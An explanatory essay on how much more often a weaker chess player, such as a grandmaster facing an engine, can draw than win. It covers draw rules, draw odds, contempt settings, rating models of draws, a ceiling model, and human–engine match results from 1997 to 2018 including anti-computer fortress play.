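# Surviving versus winning against a far stronger player: draw odds, Armageddon games, fortresses and anti-computer chess

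## Draws, odds and ratings: what the question is

Chess engines are programs that play chess, and the strongest, such as Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero (Leela), now play far better than any human. A grandmaster, who holds the highest title open to human players, has almost no chance of beating one from the normal starting position. But the game can also end in a draw. How much more likely is the grandmaster to avoid losing than to win?

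The evidence comes from matches between humans and engines on equal terms, games in which a special rule turns a draw into a win for one side, and games that the engine starts without some of its pieces. Analysts have also collected positions in which an engine has a large advantage but still cannot make progress. Organisers set up most of the games as contests or exhibitions rather than experiments, so the results need some sorting before we can learn much about survival from them.

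People concerned with advanced AI are also interested in these games, because chess against an engine is a common analogy for humans facing a superior intelligence. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, argue against the idea of an AI that gains power by playing "3-dimensional chess". The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, used handicap games against an engine to examine when extra pieces make up for a lack of skill. A 2025 post, *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, graphed the results of a version of Leela trained to play with a handicap. Chess games can also be drawn, but people who use the analogy usually discuss only winning and treat every other result as a defeat. Whether that is also a mistake about AI is a separate question.

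### How a game ends in a draw

A player wins by checkmate (an attack on the enemy king that no legal move can answer), or when the opponent resigns or runs out of time. The laws of the International Chess Federation (FIDE) provide five main ways to draw.

Three of them are in FIDE's *Article 5*. The players may agree to a draw once each has made at least one move. Stalemate, where the player to move has no legal move but is not in check, also draws the game. A player with only a king left can escape this way against a queen if the opponent is careless. The game is also drawn when no series of legal moves could lead to checkmate by either side, usually because too little material remains. For example, a king and a bishop can never checkmate a bare king.

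FIDE's *Article 9* adds threefold repetition and the fifty-move rule. A player may claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time, not necessarily in a row, with the same side to move, or when each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. An incorrect claim gives the opponent two extra minutes. If nobody claims, the game ends when the position occurs for the fifth time, or after seventy-five moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

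Only a draw by agreement needs the opponent's consent. The other four follow from the moves and the position, so the weaker side can aim for them. A player who is far behind may be able to give perpetual check, an endless series of checks that leads to a draw by repetition. They may also be able to exchange pawns and pieces until the attacker has too little left to force checkmate, or keep the position closed for fifty moves and draw despite the attacker's extra pieces.

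The weaker side has a more basic reason to want a draw. Nobody has solved chess, but players and theorists broadly agree that perfect play by both sides would end in a draw, and that White's small advantage from moving first is not enough to force a win. If that is right, the weaker player needs a serious mistake from the opponent to win, but can draw just by avoiding serious mistakes, although this is still very hard against an engine.

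The drawing margin is the largest disadvantage a side can have and still draw with correct play. Leela's evaluation scale (Lc0, 2023) gives a rough idea of it. An evaluation of +1.00 means that White has a 50% chance of winning, and removing one of Black's edge pawns from the starting position is worth about that much. So Black can start a pawn down against an equally strong opponent and still avoid defeat in about half the games.

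In shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, repetition ends only about 1–2% of professional games, and the players then start a new game to get a winner. A shogi player who repeats the position by perpetual check loses. Part of a weaker player's chance of surviving in chess therefore comes from its rules, and would not carry over to a contest with different ones.

### Handicaps, fortresses and contempt

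Chess players call a handicap "odds". With draw odds, a drawn game counts as a win for one named side. Draw odds are the smallest handicap on traditional lists. With material odds, the stronger side starts with material missing, from a single pawn to the queen or more. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, uses "odds chess" more broadly for any game in which one side starts in an unfavourable position.

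Time odds give one side less thinking time than the other. The thinking time allowed is called the time control, and 90'+30" means 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. Over sixty moves, that gives each player 120 minutes, the minimum FIDE (2023) requires to rate a classical (slow) game involving anyone rated 2400 or above. Rapid games allow each player more than 10 minutes but less than 60, and blitz games allow 10 minutes or less. Time controls matter a good deal when interpreting a result, because a defender who has to find accurate moves for hours suffers more from a short clock than an engine does.

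An Armageddon game is a single deciding game that combines two of these handicaps. Black has draw odds, and White gets compensation, usually more time. McShane (2023), in *Bidding one’s time*, compares it to a penalty shoot-out and gives five minutes for White and four for Black as a typical split. He points out that strong players draw more often, so a fair game between them needs a bigger time difference.

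A fortress is a position in which the side with less material can hold a draw because the attacker cannot break through. The defender moves a king or another piece back and forth behind a barrier. Anti-computer play means choosing positions that an engine handles badly, even if the moves are not the best against a human. For instance, a player might avoid early tactics and slowly build an advantage that lies beyond the engine's search depth.

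Engine programmers use a setting called contempt for the opposite purpose. It makes an engine avoid draws and simplifications, on the assumption that its opponent is weaker. An engine chooses moves by scoring the positions they lead to, and a draw normally scores zero. Costalba (2012), in *Add experimental contempt factor*, described a very crude version for Stockfish, which gives a negative score to lines that end in repetition or reach the fifty-move limit. Mediocre Chess' *Contempt factor*, a programmer's note for a smaller engine, explains that if a draw scores −50, on a scale where a pawn is usually worth about 100, the engine will turn down a draw unless it is more than 50 points behind.

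Leela's contempt setting starts from the difference in rating. Since 2019 its neural network has estimated separate chances of a win, a draw and a loss, where earlier versions gave only a single expected score. The 2023 release adjusts those chances to the strength of the two players. The grandmaster Sadler explains in *setting up wdl contempt for leela in nibbler* that if the user tells Leela the opponent is 400 points weaker, it will look for sharper play. A move that keeps the game going may not be the soundest one, and the Lc0 team warns that high settings can lead it to overplay the position. The setting matters to a human who wants only to survive, because an engine that scores a draw as zero will settle for one in any position it judges slightly worse for itself, while the same engine with contempt may play on.

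### Expected score, win rate and survival rate

An Elo rating is a number for playing strength, and the gap between two ratings predicts the expected score between the players. The system takes its name from Arpad Elo, the physics professor who devised it. Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, gives the formula. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, then A's expected score in one game is

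E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Suppose A is 400 points stronger. The exponent is then −1, and E_A = 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. The weaker player's expected score is the remaining 0.09. (FIDE's printed table has 0.92 and 0.08, because Elo worked it out from a slightly different curve.)

A win scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, so the expected score is the chance of winning plus half the chance of drawing. An expected score of 0.91 is therefore not the same as a 91% chance of winning. A weaker player who should collect about 9 points in 100 games could do so with 9 wins and 91 losses, or with 18 draws and 82 losses. The formula gives both records the same score, but the player with 18 draws avoided defeat twice as often.

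The win rate is the share of games that the weaker player wins, and the survival rate is the share that the weaker player wins or draws. If E is the weaker player's expected score, w the win rate and d the share of draws, then E = w + d/2, so the survival rate, w + d, equals 2E − w. For a given expected score, the survival rate therefore rises as the win rate falls, reaching a maximum of 2E when the weaker player never wins. The rating gap determines this maximum but not how far below it the survival rate falls.

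Games between humans show how a weaker player's results tend to split between wins and draws. Milvang used 7.67 million results from FIDE-rated tournaments at classical time controls, played between January 2016 and April 2023. In games where the two ratings averaged about 2000, which is well below master strength, players with Black who were rated about 400 points below their opponents won 4% and drew 10%, so they survived in 14%. Players with White and the same deficit won between 5% and 6% and survived in 18%. With either colour, the weaker player survived more than three times as often as they won, but still lost the great majority of games.

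The split also changes with the standard of play. In Milvang's data, draws made up 22% of games overall where the ratings averaged 1800, and 40% where they averaged 2400. Stronger players therefore get a larger share of a given expected score from draws.

A player rated 500 or 600 points above an opponent would probably still give up at least one draw in ten or twenty games, according to ChessBase's *The Elo rating system*. ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* shows how such a draw affects ratings, using the example of a grandmaster rated 2650 who plays an opponent rated 1900. The rating table gives the grandmaster an expected score of 100%, so the grandmaster gains no rating points for a win, loses 5 for a draw and loses 10 for a defeat.

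None of this transfers directly to a grandmaster against an engine. Elo ratings compare players only within the same pool of opponents. Humans earn FIDE ratings mostly against other humans, while engines earn theirs on separate lists, against other engines. The formula therefore cannot safely turn the difference between a FIDE rating and an engine rating into an expected score. Also, the stronger player in Milvang's games was a human who sometimes tired, misjudged a position or agreed to an early draw. A modern engine gives its opponents far fewer such chances.

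## What theory says a draw is worth

The expected score does not determine how often a weaker player draws, so estimating the chance of survival requires an assumption about what causes draws. Rating programs treat a draw as the result of a close contest, and under their formulas a weaker player's chances of winning and of surviving both shrink towards zero as the opponent improves. But if chess is a draw with correct play, a game is also drawn when neither side makes a serious mistake. A careful player could then keep drawing against an opponent of any strength, even with no real chance of winning.

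### The rating model

Coulom's *Bayesian Elo Rating* explains why a rating program needs a rule for draws. His free tool, BayesElo, estimates ratings from a file of games. To calculate how likely the results would be under different ratings, it needs separate probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss.

BayesElo uses a formula that the statisticians Rao and Kupper published in 1967. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, retell the reasoning behind it. Rao and Kupper were thinking of judges who compare two items. A judge cannot perceive a very small difference and declares a tie, so one item wins only if the difference exceeds a threshold. In chess, the threshold becomes a number of rating points, d, by which one player has to outperform the other to win. If the weaker side is g points behind, then

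chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((g + d)/400))

chance of avoiding defeat = 1 / (1 + 10^((g − d)/400))

The difference between the two is the chance of a draw. If d is zero, there are no draws and both lines reduce to the ordinary Elo formula.

A player with draw odds only has to avoid defeat, so the second line gives their chance of taking the game. That line is the ordinary formula for a gap of g − d, so draw odds cut the gap by exactly d points. With d = 215, a player who is 400 points weaker and has draw odds has the same chance as a player who is 185 points weaker in a game without draws. This assumes that both sides play as they normally would. In practice, the player with draw odds can aim for a draw and the opponent has to avoid one. Armageddon games give some evidence of how this affects results.

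The formulas also fix how much more likely survival is than victory. When g is large, the 1 in each denominator hardly matters, and the ratio of the two chances approaches

10^((g + d)/400) / 10^((g − d)/400) = 10^(d/200)

Against a much stronger opponent, the weaker side's chance of surviving is a fixed multiple of its chance of winning, regardless of the exact rating gap. Each further 400 rating points divides both chances by about ten.

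The share of draws between equal players, D, determines d. Setting g to zero and rearranging gives d = 400 × log10((1 + D)/(1 − D)). The table lists d for three values of D.

| Draws between equals | d | Gap 400: wins | Gap 400: survives | Gap 800: wins | Gap 800: survives | Limit of survival ÷ wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 127 | 4.6% | 17.2% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 4.3 |
| 55% | 215 | 2.8% | 25.6% | 0.3% | 3.3% | 12 |
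| 95% | 636 | 0.3% | 79.6% | 0.03% | 28.0% | about 1,500 |

All three values of D occur in real chess. In Milvang's tournament data, equally rated players drew 37% of their games when their ratings averaged 2000. His fitted formula, a Rao–Kupper type with separate thresholds for White and Black, gives about 54% at an average of 2600. According to Harvard Gazette's *Breaking chess's rating stalemate* (2026), elite grandmasters draw more than 70% of their games. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and increasingly consult engines, the figure is about 95%.

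Milvang's data also allow a rough check of the formula. A draw share of 37% gives d = 136, so a player who is 400 points weaker should win 4.4% of games and survive in 18%. Averaged over the two colours, the real figures were 4.8% and 16%, which is close for such a simple formula.

The gap in this model differs slightly from an ordinary Elo gap. With d = 215 and g = 400, the weaker side's expected score is 14%, while the Elo formula gives 9%. Matching the Elo figure requires a g of about 496, at which the weaker side wins 1.6% of games and survives in about 17%. The survival figures in the table are therefore somewhat too high if we read the gaps as differences on an ordinary rating list.

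### Davidson's formula, and why d is not constant

In 1970 another statistician, Davidson, proposed making the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two sides' chances of winning. Unlike Rao and Kupper's formula, his keeps the ratio of wins to losses equal to the ratio of the players' strengths.

The contrast is easiest to see in a pair of identities from the computer chess forum TalkChess, which Michel, in *1 draw=1 win + 1 loss (always!)*, set out:

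Rao–Kupper: P(draw) = c × P(win) × P(loss), where c = 10^(d/200) − 1

Davidson: P(draw)² = c × P(win) × P(loss), with a different constant c

For a much weaker player, P(loss) stays close to 1 as the gap in strength widens. If that player's wins become a hundred times rarer, draws also become a hundred times rarer under Rao and Kupper's formula, but only ten times rarer under Davidson's. Under Davidson's formula, the chance of surviving therefore keeps growing relative to the chance of winning.

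The choice of formula affects the win rate much more than the survival rate. The middle row of the table can be recalculated with Davidson's formula, keeping the same expected scores and the same 55% of draws between equals. At the smaller gap, the weaker player now wins 1.5% of games instead of 2.8% and survives in 27% instead of 25.6%. At the larger gap, the win rate drops from 0.3% to 0.02%, while survival rises only from 3.3% to 3.6%. Survival changes little because both formulas put it close to its maximum, which is twice the expected score.

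The evidence is mixed on which formula fits chess better. Laskos, in *Empirically 1 win + 1 loss ~ 2 draws*, tested both on about 50,000 games between engines up to 1,500 points apart. A chi-square test rejected Rao and Kupper's formula (p = 0.0008) but not Davidson's (p = 0.11). Daniel Shawul, an engine programmer, objected that Laskos had too few data points and had only fitted the formulas to results, without predicting new ones, but he did not dispute the conclusion. In a later reply to Michel (2019), in *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm*, Shawul wrote that he and a co-author had compared three draw models and that Davidson's fitted chess best.

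In Milvang's data on human games, however, both formulas predict too many draws at a 400-point gap. From the share of wins and losses, Rao and Kupper's formula implies about 15% draws and Davidson's about 24%, but the players drew about 11%. Some of the lower-rated players may have been improving quickly and so were stronger than their ratings, which would produce extra upsets. Joe (1990), in *Extended Use of Paired Comparison Models, with Application to Chess Rankings*, found that Davidson's formula also fitted the careers of 64 top players badly, because some of them drew far more often than others. Neither formula accounts for such differences in style.

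Both formulas also treat the tendency to draw as a constant, when it rises with the standard of play. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, confirmed this in 19,453 games from international events, comparing games with similar rating gaps. He then fitted a version of Davidson's formula in which draws become more likely as the players' average strength increases, using 24,888 games from the US Open. Leaving aside the advantage of the white pieces, it gives 24% draws between two players rated 1500 and about 28% between two players rated about 1850. (The paper prints 49% for the stronger pair, but the calculation leaves the players' strengths out of the chances of a decisive result.)

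Engines show the same trend over a wider range. In *Advantage for White; Bayeselo (to Rémi Coulom)*, Edmund fitted BayesElo's formula to 394,860 engine games and found that d rose by almost 10 points for every 100 points of average rating, from about 52 for the weakest engines on the list to 180 for the strongest. The *Elo Win Probability Calculator*, an online tool, similarly gives draw odds a value of about 113 points for players rated 2000 and 204 for players rated 2600.

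A rising d helps the weaker player very little against an opponent who keeps improving. If the stronger side gains 400 points, the average of the two ratings rises by 200, and d rises by about 19 on Edmund's figures. The chance of survival then falls about ninefold instead of tenfold.

### The ceiling model

In the discussion Michel started in 2019, a poster called towforce objected to this whole approach. He argued that if optimal chess is a draw, then every game above some level of skill will be a draw, and a rating system that does not allow for this is fundamentally flawed. This leads to a model in which survival depends mainly on the weaker player's mistakes.

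If the starting position is a draw with correct play, a player who never moves into a theoretically lost position will never lose, even against perfect play.

Real players do make such mistakes. For illustration, let a game contain n moves at which the weaker player could go wrong, and let the chance of a losing mistake at each one be e. A perfect opponent punishes every mistake and makes none, so the weaker player never wins and survives with probability

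(1 − e)^n

This expression does not depend on the opponent's rating. As the opponent approaches perfect play, the weaker player's win rate falls to zero but the survival rate settles at this level, so the ratio of survival rate to win rate grows without bound.

The table uses n = 40. Its last column shows how far a perfect opponent's Elo rating could be above the weaker player's. If the weaker player draws a share S of games and loses the rest, their expected score is S/2, which the Elo formula converts to a gap of 400 × log10((2 − S)/S).

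| Chance of a losing mistake at each critical move | Survival against perfect play | Largest possible Elo gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% | about 14 |
| 1% | 67% | about 120 |
| 5% | 13% | about 465 |
| 10% | 1.5% | about 850 |

Small differences in the error rate greatly change how often a player survives. A player who goes wrong at one critical move in a hundred survives two games in three, while one who goes wrong at one in ten almost always loses. So the ceiling model does not imply that a human would often survive against an engine, because the ceiling is close to zero for a player with a high error rate. In a short match, nobody could tell the two models apart from such a player's results.

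The calculation also treats every critical move as equally hard, although in a real game the opponent has some influence over how hard each one is. A perfect player who sees only wins, draws and losses has no reason to prefer one drawing move to another, and might allow an easy repetition. A human would survive less often against an equally perfect player who always chose the drawing move that was hardest to answer. An engine with contempt attempts something similar when it turns down a safe draw to keep the game difficult.

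Errors can also build up gradually. Rein Halbersma, replying to Michel in the earlier discussion, suggested treating the evaluation of a position as a random walk, which moves up and down by chance and drifts according to both players' errors. A player wins when the evaluation crosses a threshold, so the weaker player survives if small inaccuracies do not add up to the full drawing margin before the game ends. The same ceiling appears once the stronger player stops making errors, because then only the weaker player's play moves the evaluation.

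### Tic-tac-toe, checkers and Go

Tic-tac-toe is the simplest example of this ceiling. The game is a draw if neither player makes a mistake, and most people learn to avoid mistakes after some practice. They will then draw against any computer, however powerful. The rating model gives the wrong answer if we imagine the computer is rated thousands of points higher. The computer could never earn such a rating against competent opponents, because it would draw with all of them.

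Checkers is much harder, but the best humans also came close to playing it perfectly. In the 1990s two of them, Marion Tinsley and Don Lafferty, played a series of matches against Chinook, a program from the University of Alberta. Tinsley, the reigning world champion, won the first match in London, according to the university's *1992 Man vs. Machine World Championship*. The university's *1994 Man vs. Machine World Championship* reports that Tinsley withdrew from the rematch in Boston through illness after six draws, and that Lafferty then tied with the program over 20 games. Chinook beat Lafferty by a single game in Petal, Mississippi, in 1995, according to the university's *Man vs. Machine World Championship*.

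| Match against Chinook | Human wins | Draws | Human losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinsley, 1992 | 4 | 33 | 2 |
| Tinsley, 1994 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Lafferty, 1994 | 1 | 18 | 1 |
| Lafferty, 1995 | 0 | 31 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 88 | 4 |

The humans won 5% of the 97 games and survived in 96%. Chinook's team resigned one of the games Tinsley won in 1992, according to Sports Illustrated's *A Checkered Career* (1992).

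These results alone do not favour the ceiling model. Chinook was not far stronger than its opponents in these matches, and it lost the first. Two nearly equal players who draw more than 90% of their games also fit the rating model, with a very large d. The rating model does not explain why so many games are drawn, and a proof about checkers itself is better evidence on that question than any match. Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the Chinook project, already believed in 1992 that checkers could be solved like tic-tac-toe, and in 2007 he and his colleagues completed a computer proof that it is a draw with correct play by both sides. The proof provides a way to draw from the starting position against any opponent. A future program could therefore be far better than Chinook at setting problems and still be unable to beat a player who answered every one correctly.

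Go has almost no draws. The player with the most points at the end wins, and White usually receives 6.5 or 7.5 extra points to make up for moving second. The half point rules out a tie, though a few rare repeating positions can leave a game without a result. In the rating model, d is therefore practically zero, so surviving means winning. One side also has a theoretical win from the first move, and if that side is the stronger player, correct play by the weaker one only reduces the size of the defeat.

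Hex, a board game in which two players try to connect opposite edges, has no draws. In a reply to Edmund, Shawul argues that the first player must win with perfect play. Only one side can connect, and an extra move never hurts, so the first player could take over any winning strategy the second player had. A weaker player who moves second therefore has neither a draw nor a forced win to aim for.

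### Where chess lies between them

Nobody has proved that chess is a draw, as has been done for checkers. In a 2020 discussion, *How close can we come to proving that white draws?*, Corbit insisted that believing chess is a draw is different from proving it. Another poster had argued that statistics, opening databases and years of engine analysis together proved it. Corbit agreed that chess is probably a draw, but gave him a position from an ordinary opening and asked him to prove it was drawn. Corbit's own engine had searched the position for several minutes on 62 processor threads and kept evaluating it at zero, but he counted this only as evidence. The correspondence world champion Hans Berliner was one of the few experts who thought that White might have a forced win.

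If the starting position is a draw, the weaker side can give away only so much before it is lost. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who worked on the engine Komodo, has tried to find that limit by experiment. Replying to Chessqueen in *Does playing with White without the e2 or d2 pawn make it even* (2022), he described hundreds of games between top engines in which White started without one pawn.

White drew most of the games when missing a pawn at the edge of the board, but lost most of them when missing the f-pawn or the g-pawn, which shelter the king. With any of the four remaining pawns missing, White drew nearly half the games and lost almost all the others. Kaufman estimates that in those four cases the first move and the extra freedom for White's pieces are worth about 0.3 of a pawn, which leaves White about 0.7 of a pawn behind. He puts that right at the line between a draw and a loss.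 He would bet slightly on Black, but he thinks nobody can tell whether these positions are theoretically lost.

The 0.7 threshold is in traditional pawn units and roughly corresponds to an evaluation of 1.00 on the scale that Leela and other modern engines use.

A margin measured in games between imperfect engines might just reflect their mistakes, in which case we would expect it to shift as engines improve. In a January 2026 reply in *I wonder if chess is a draw with less ranks*, Kaufman recalled, without giving data, that the evaluation needed for balance hardly differed between engines rated 2800 and engines rated 3600. If he is right, the margin is probably a property of the game itself, as the ceiling model requires.

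Kaufman and jkominek also discussed the human error rate, the other half of the ceiling model. Jkominek thought that grandmasters could fairly reliably secure a draw when they needed one. Kaufman gave this no weight outside memorised openings, and suspected that finding the only drawing move is about as hard as finding the only winning move. On his view, a drawing margin exists, but humans have no special talent for staying within it.

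The few estimates of how strong perfect play would be are weak. Edmund extended the trends in his engine data by more than 4,500 points, to players rated 8000, and calculated that they would draw 94.5% of their games, with White winning 4% and Black 1.5%. H. G. Muller, another engine programmer, thought the same data showed the share of draws levelling off at about 42% once the average rating passed 2950. He also warned that games between the highest-rated engines tend to be between close rivals, which by itself produces more draws.

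BayesElo's formula cannot show a limit to playing strength, because under it the draw rate between equal players approaches 100% without ever reaching it. The ceiling model does imply a limit. If a perfect player would still draw a certain share of games against the best existing engines, that share determines how far above them it can be rated. Correspondence chess may already be near that point. Austin Lockwood of the International Correspondence Chess Federation told the Harvard Gazette that strong players find it increasingly difficult to win "even against a relatively weaker player". The ceiling model predicts this for players who have engines to catch their mistakes, but the weaker players here have engines too, so the real difference in strength may be small.

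### What data would tell the models apart

A direct test would keep one player fixed and gradually make the opponent stronger. Under the rating model with d = 215, survival falls from 25.6% at a gap of 400 points to 3.3% at 800 and 0.3% at 1200. Under the ceiling model, it also falls at first, as the opponent stops missing chances, but then levels off. The fixed player must be good enough for the ceiling to be well above zero.

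The number of positions the engine examines before each move would measure the opponent's strength better than Elo points, because the experimenter sets it and no result can change it. Ratings come from results, so if the fixed player goes on drawing a tenth of the games, the stronger side's rating stops rising and the gap never reaches 1200. The results would then seem to fit the rating model, even though the draws had limited the stronger side's score. Coulom made a related point in his reply to Edmund, writing that a match between frequencies and a formula does not show that the formula is good, since the same formula produced the ratings. He preferred to compare how well different models predict results, though he acknowledged that this takes a huge number of games. Muller thought it would be enough to calculate the ratings from half the games and test them on the other half. That removes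 the circularity, but it would not reveal a limit on the stronger side's score.

Another test is the ratio of survival to victory, which approaches a constant under Rao and Kupper's formula as the rating gap widens but keeps growing under Davidson's formula and the ceiling model. Wins by the weaker player are so rare that a match of eight or ten games between a grandmaster and an engine reveals practically nothing about the ratio. At the 800-point gap in the earlier example, Rao and Kupper's formula gives about 29 wins in 10,000 games and Davidson's about 2. Engines can play thousands of games against each other, and Laskos's results, which favour Davidson, show draws declining more slowly than wins as the gap widens, but they do not show survival levelling off.

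For humans, it may be more practical to measure the error rate directly. An analyst could take a grandmaster's games, use a strong engine to find every move that turned a drawn position into a lost one, and calculate the share of games with no such move. That share estimates how often the grandmaster would survive against an opponent who punished every mistake. The games would have to be against engines, preferably with the grandmaster trying to draw, because human opponents set easier problems and the estimate would be too high.

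## Level matches and anti-computer play, 1997 to 2018

Chess engines overtook the best human players between 1997 and 2006. World champions and other leading grandmasters kept playing them on equal terms during those years, so the results show how often humans won and drew as the engines improved. The evidence is rough because there are only a few dozen serious games, and the players and hardware changed from match to match.

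### The match results

The table gives the results from the human side. Every match before 2018 used a classical time control. In the two team contests in Bilbao, Spain, three grandmasters played four games each against the engines Hydra, Fritz and Junior.

| Match | Games | Wins | Draws | Losses | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kasparov–Deep Blue, 1997 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| Kramnik–Deep Fritz, 2002 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 75% |
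| Kasparov–Deep Junior, 2003 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 83% |
| Kasparov–X3D Fritz, 2003 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 75% |
| Bilbao, 2004 | 12 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 50% |
| Adams–Hydra, 2005 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 17% |
| Bilbao, 2005 | 12 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 58% |
| Kramnik–Deep Fritz, 2006 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| Tang–Leela, 2018 (rapid and faster) | 44 | 1 | 6 | 37 | 16% |

The conditions favoured the computer in 1997 and the human in 2002. In 1997 IBM's team could study hundreds of games by Garry Kasparov, then world champion, and could adjust Deep Blue between games, while Kasparov had no access to the machine's recent games. For the 2002 match, Vladimir Kramnik, who had since taken Kasparov's title, practised for months against a copy of Deep Fritz, and the programmers could not change the engine after a set date. If a game went beyond 56 moves, he could also adjourn it and analyse overnight with his copy.

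Humans sometimes drew without being in trouble. FIDE's *Surprise Draw Ends Man vs Machine Match 3:3* (2003) describes Kasparov's four draws with Deep Junior. He missed a chance in one, and in another he defended a slightly worse position until he reached a drawn endgame. In the fifth game the engine unexpectedly sacrificed a bishop, and he forced a repetition rather than risk working out the consequences at the board. He agreed to a draw in the last game although, according to ChessBase, almost every grandmaster in the room thought he had good winning chances. Kasparov explained that "the top priority on my agenda today was not to lose". He lost only one game in the match, after taking risks in time trouble and missing a certain draw.

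IEEE Spectrum's *Rise of the Machines* (2005) describes Hydra as a cluster of 64 computers. Michael Adams, the world number seven, drew one of his six games against it and lost the rest. But engines no longer needed such hardware to beat grandmasters. In Bilbao in 2004, Fritz scored 3.5 points out of 4 running on a laptop.

Kramnik lost two games in 2006. In the second game he overlooked a checkmate in one move in an even position. In the last game he needed a win to tie the match, chose an aggressive opening and lost badly. Neither loss had much to do with being outplayed in a long defence. He steered for quiet positions in the other four games and drew them all.

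### How long draws outlasted wins

In the first four matches, the humans won 5 of 24 games (21%) and survived in 18 (75%). In the next four, from 2004 to 2006, they won 2 of 36 (6%) and survived in 18 (50%). The win rate fell by almost three quarters, and the survival rate by a third.

The games against Hydra show the same pattern more sharply. Between Bilbao and the Adams match, grandmasters played Hydra 14 times, drawing 4 games and winning none. Against Fritz and Junior in the same years, they won 2 of 22 games and survived in 14.

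These figures fit the rating model well. The humans scored 14% against Hydra. For a player with that score, Rao and Kupper's formula with d = 215 gives about 0.4 wins and 3.6 survivals in 14 games. The actual numbers were 0 and 4. The figures are also consistent with the ceiling model, because engines still made mistakes in 2006. Several commentators thought Kramnik missed a win in the first game of his match that year.

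The last known human win against a top engine under normal tournament conditions came on 21 November 2005, when Ruslan Ponomariov beat Fritz in Bilbao. Kramnik last drew with Deep Fritz about a year later, in early December 2006. In September 2008 the grandmaster Vadim Milov, ranked 28th in the world, played two level games with White against Rybka, then the leading engine, and drew one. Counting that draw would extend the gap between the last human win and the last draw to two years and ten months, but the two games were part of a longer match at material odds.

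Neither figure is good evidence of when draws became impossible. After Kramnik's defeat the organisers lost interest in level matches, and Monty Newborn, a computer scientist at McGill University, said "The science is done." Draws stopped partly because these matches were no longer being played. The last win is also a weak marker of when winning became impossible. A player with a 6% chance of winning each game would go six games without a win about 70% of the time, so Kramnik's winless match in 2006 is poor evidence that the chance had disappeared.

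The only later match in the table, between grandmaster Andrew Tang and Leela in April 2018, was much faster. Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang Defends Humanity Against Leela Chess Zero* reports that Tang lost both rapid games and all four blitz games. He then drew three of eight games in which each player had one minute. In another 30 games, most with only 15 seconds a side, he won one and drew three.

Tang's win came after Leela spent less than a tenth of a second on a move that lost its queen. The organisers estimated that a quarter of a second would have been enough to avoid the mistake. His three draws at one minute are more relevant to survival, because in each he set up a fortress and held it until the fifty-move rule ended the game, once after 170 moves. Leela was far weaker then than it is now, and ran on a single consumer graphics card. The match shows that a human could hold a fortress against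 an early neural network engine in very fast games, but not how often a grandmaster would draw a slow game against a current one.

### How anti-computer play worked

The engines of this period looked ahead a limited number of moves, then scored the resulting positions by rules of thumb, such as counting material. In 2005 Fritz searched about 16 half-moves ahead, or eight moves by each side. It could account for events beyond this limit, which programmers call the search horizon, only if its scoring rules indirectly reflected them.

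A human using anti-computer play began by closing the position. When the pawns on both sides block each other, the pieces have few squares to go to, and an engine has less to calculate. The human then removed the remaining tactics by keeping the king safe and avoiding open lines. Next, the human carried out a slow plan whose effects lay beyond the engine's search depth, while the engine moved its pieces back and forth. If the human had no such plan, waiting was often enough, because the engine might damage its own position to avoid a draw.

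Kasparov's win against X3D Fritz in 2003 is a clear example of the slow plan. He advanced a chain of pawns deep into Black's side of the board, leaving a weak black pawn behind it. The Washington Times (2003) compared the game with one from 1948, in which Paul Keres played Black in almost the same position. Keres saw that he could not save the weak pawn in the long run, so he immediately advanced his pawns on the other side and won. Fritz instead moved a bishop forward and then back. Kasparov won the pawn, temporarily gave it back to prepare an invasion along the edge of the board, and had a decisive advantage by move 45, when the engine's operators resigned.

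Closing the position helps a player draw more than it helps them win. Rustam Kasimdzhanov found this in a one-game exhibition against a version of Fritz in June 2005, which IEEE Spectrum covered. He got the kind of closed position he wanted, and the grandmaster Lev Alburt, who was in the audience, estimated that Kasimdzhanov would have had about an 80% chance of winning from there against another top grandmaster. But to win, he had to open the position eventually, and he seems to have done so too early. With less than three minutes left on his clock to the engine's 35, he repeated moves for a draw.

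People doubted at the time whether anti-computer play was worth the effort. In 1997 Kasparov chose unusual openings to take Deep Blue out of its library of prepared moves, but this backfired. He later wrote that he had also been playing "anti-Kasparov chess", because the passive style did not suit him. Kramnik won two games against Fritz in 2002 with a patient approach, but he had trained against the same version of the engine for months. When he switched to a sacrificial attack in the sixth game, Fritz defended well and he resigned. Later analysis suggested that Fritz probably had no forced win, so Kramnik may have resigned a drawn position.

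### Rybka and the fifty-move rule

Hikaru Nakamura's blitz win over Rybka in 2008 shows how an engine could turn a draw into a loss. Each player had three minutes for the whole game, with no extra time per move. Copeland goes through the game in *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess*. Nakamura, playing Black, deliberately opened badly to invite Rybka to gain space. Rybka pushed its pawns forward until the position was completely blocked. Nakamura then gave up each of his rooks for a less valuable piece. This put Rybka well ahead by the usual count of piece values, but rooks need open lines, and the position had none.

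Neither side could now make progress, and the fifty-move limit was approaching. Suppose an engine scores such a position as two pawns in its favour. As long as the limit is beyond its search horizon, it can move back and forth and keep that score. Once the limit is within the horizon, every line without a capture or pawn move ends in a draw and scores zero. A pawn move that loses a pawn resets the count and might still score one pawn in the engine's favour, so the engine plays it. The move would make sense if the original score were right, but the advantage in a blocked position is often worthless, and then the engine loses a pawn for nothing.

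Nakamura's sacrifices therefore both lured Rybka into taking material and raised its score further above zero, so that it would make bigger concessions to avoid the draw. Rybka opened the position with a pawn move that Copeland calls a serious error. Very short of time, it then missed a fortress that would have saved it. Nakamura broke through, promoted most of his remaining pawns to bishops for fun, and gave checkmate on move 271.

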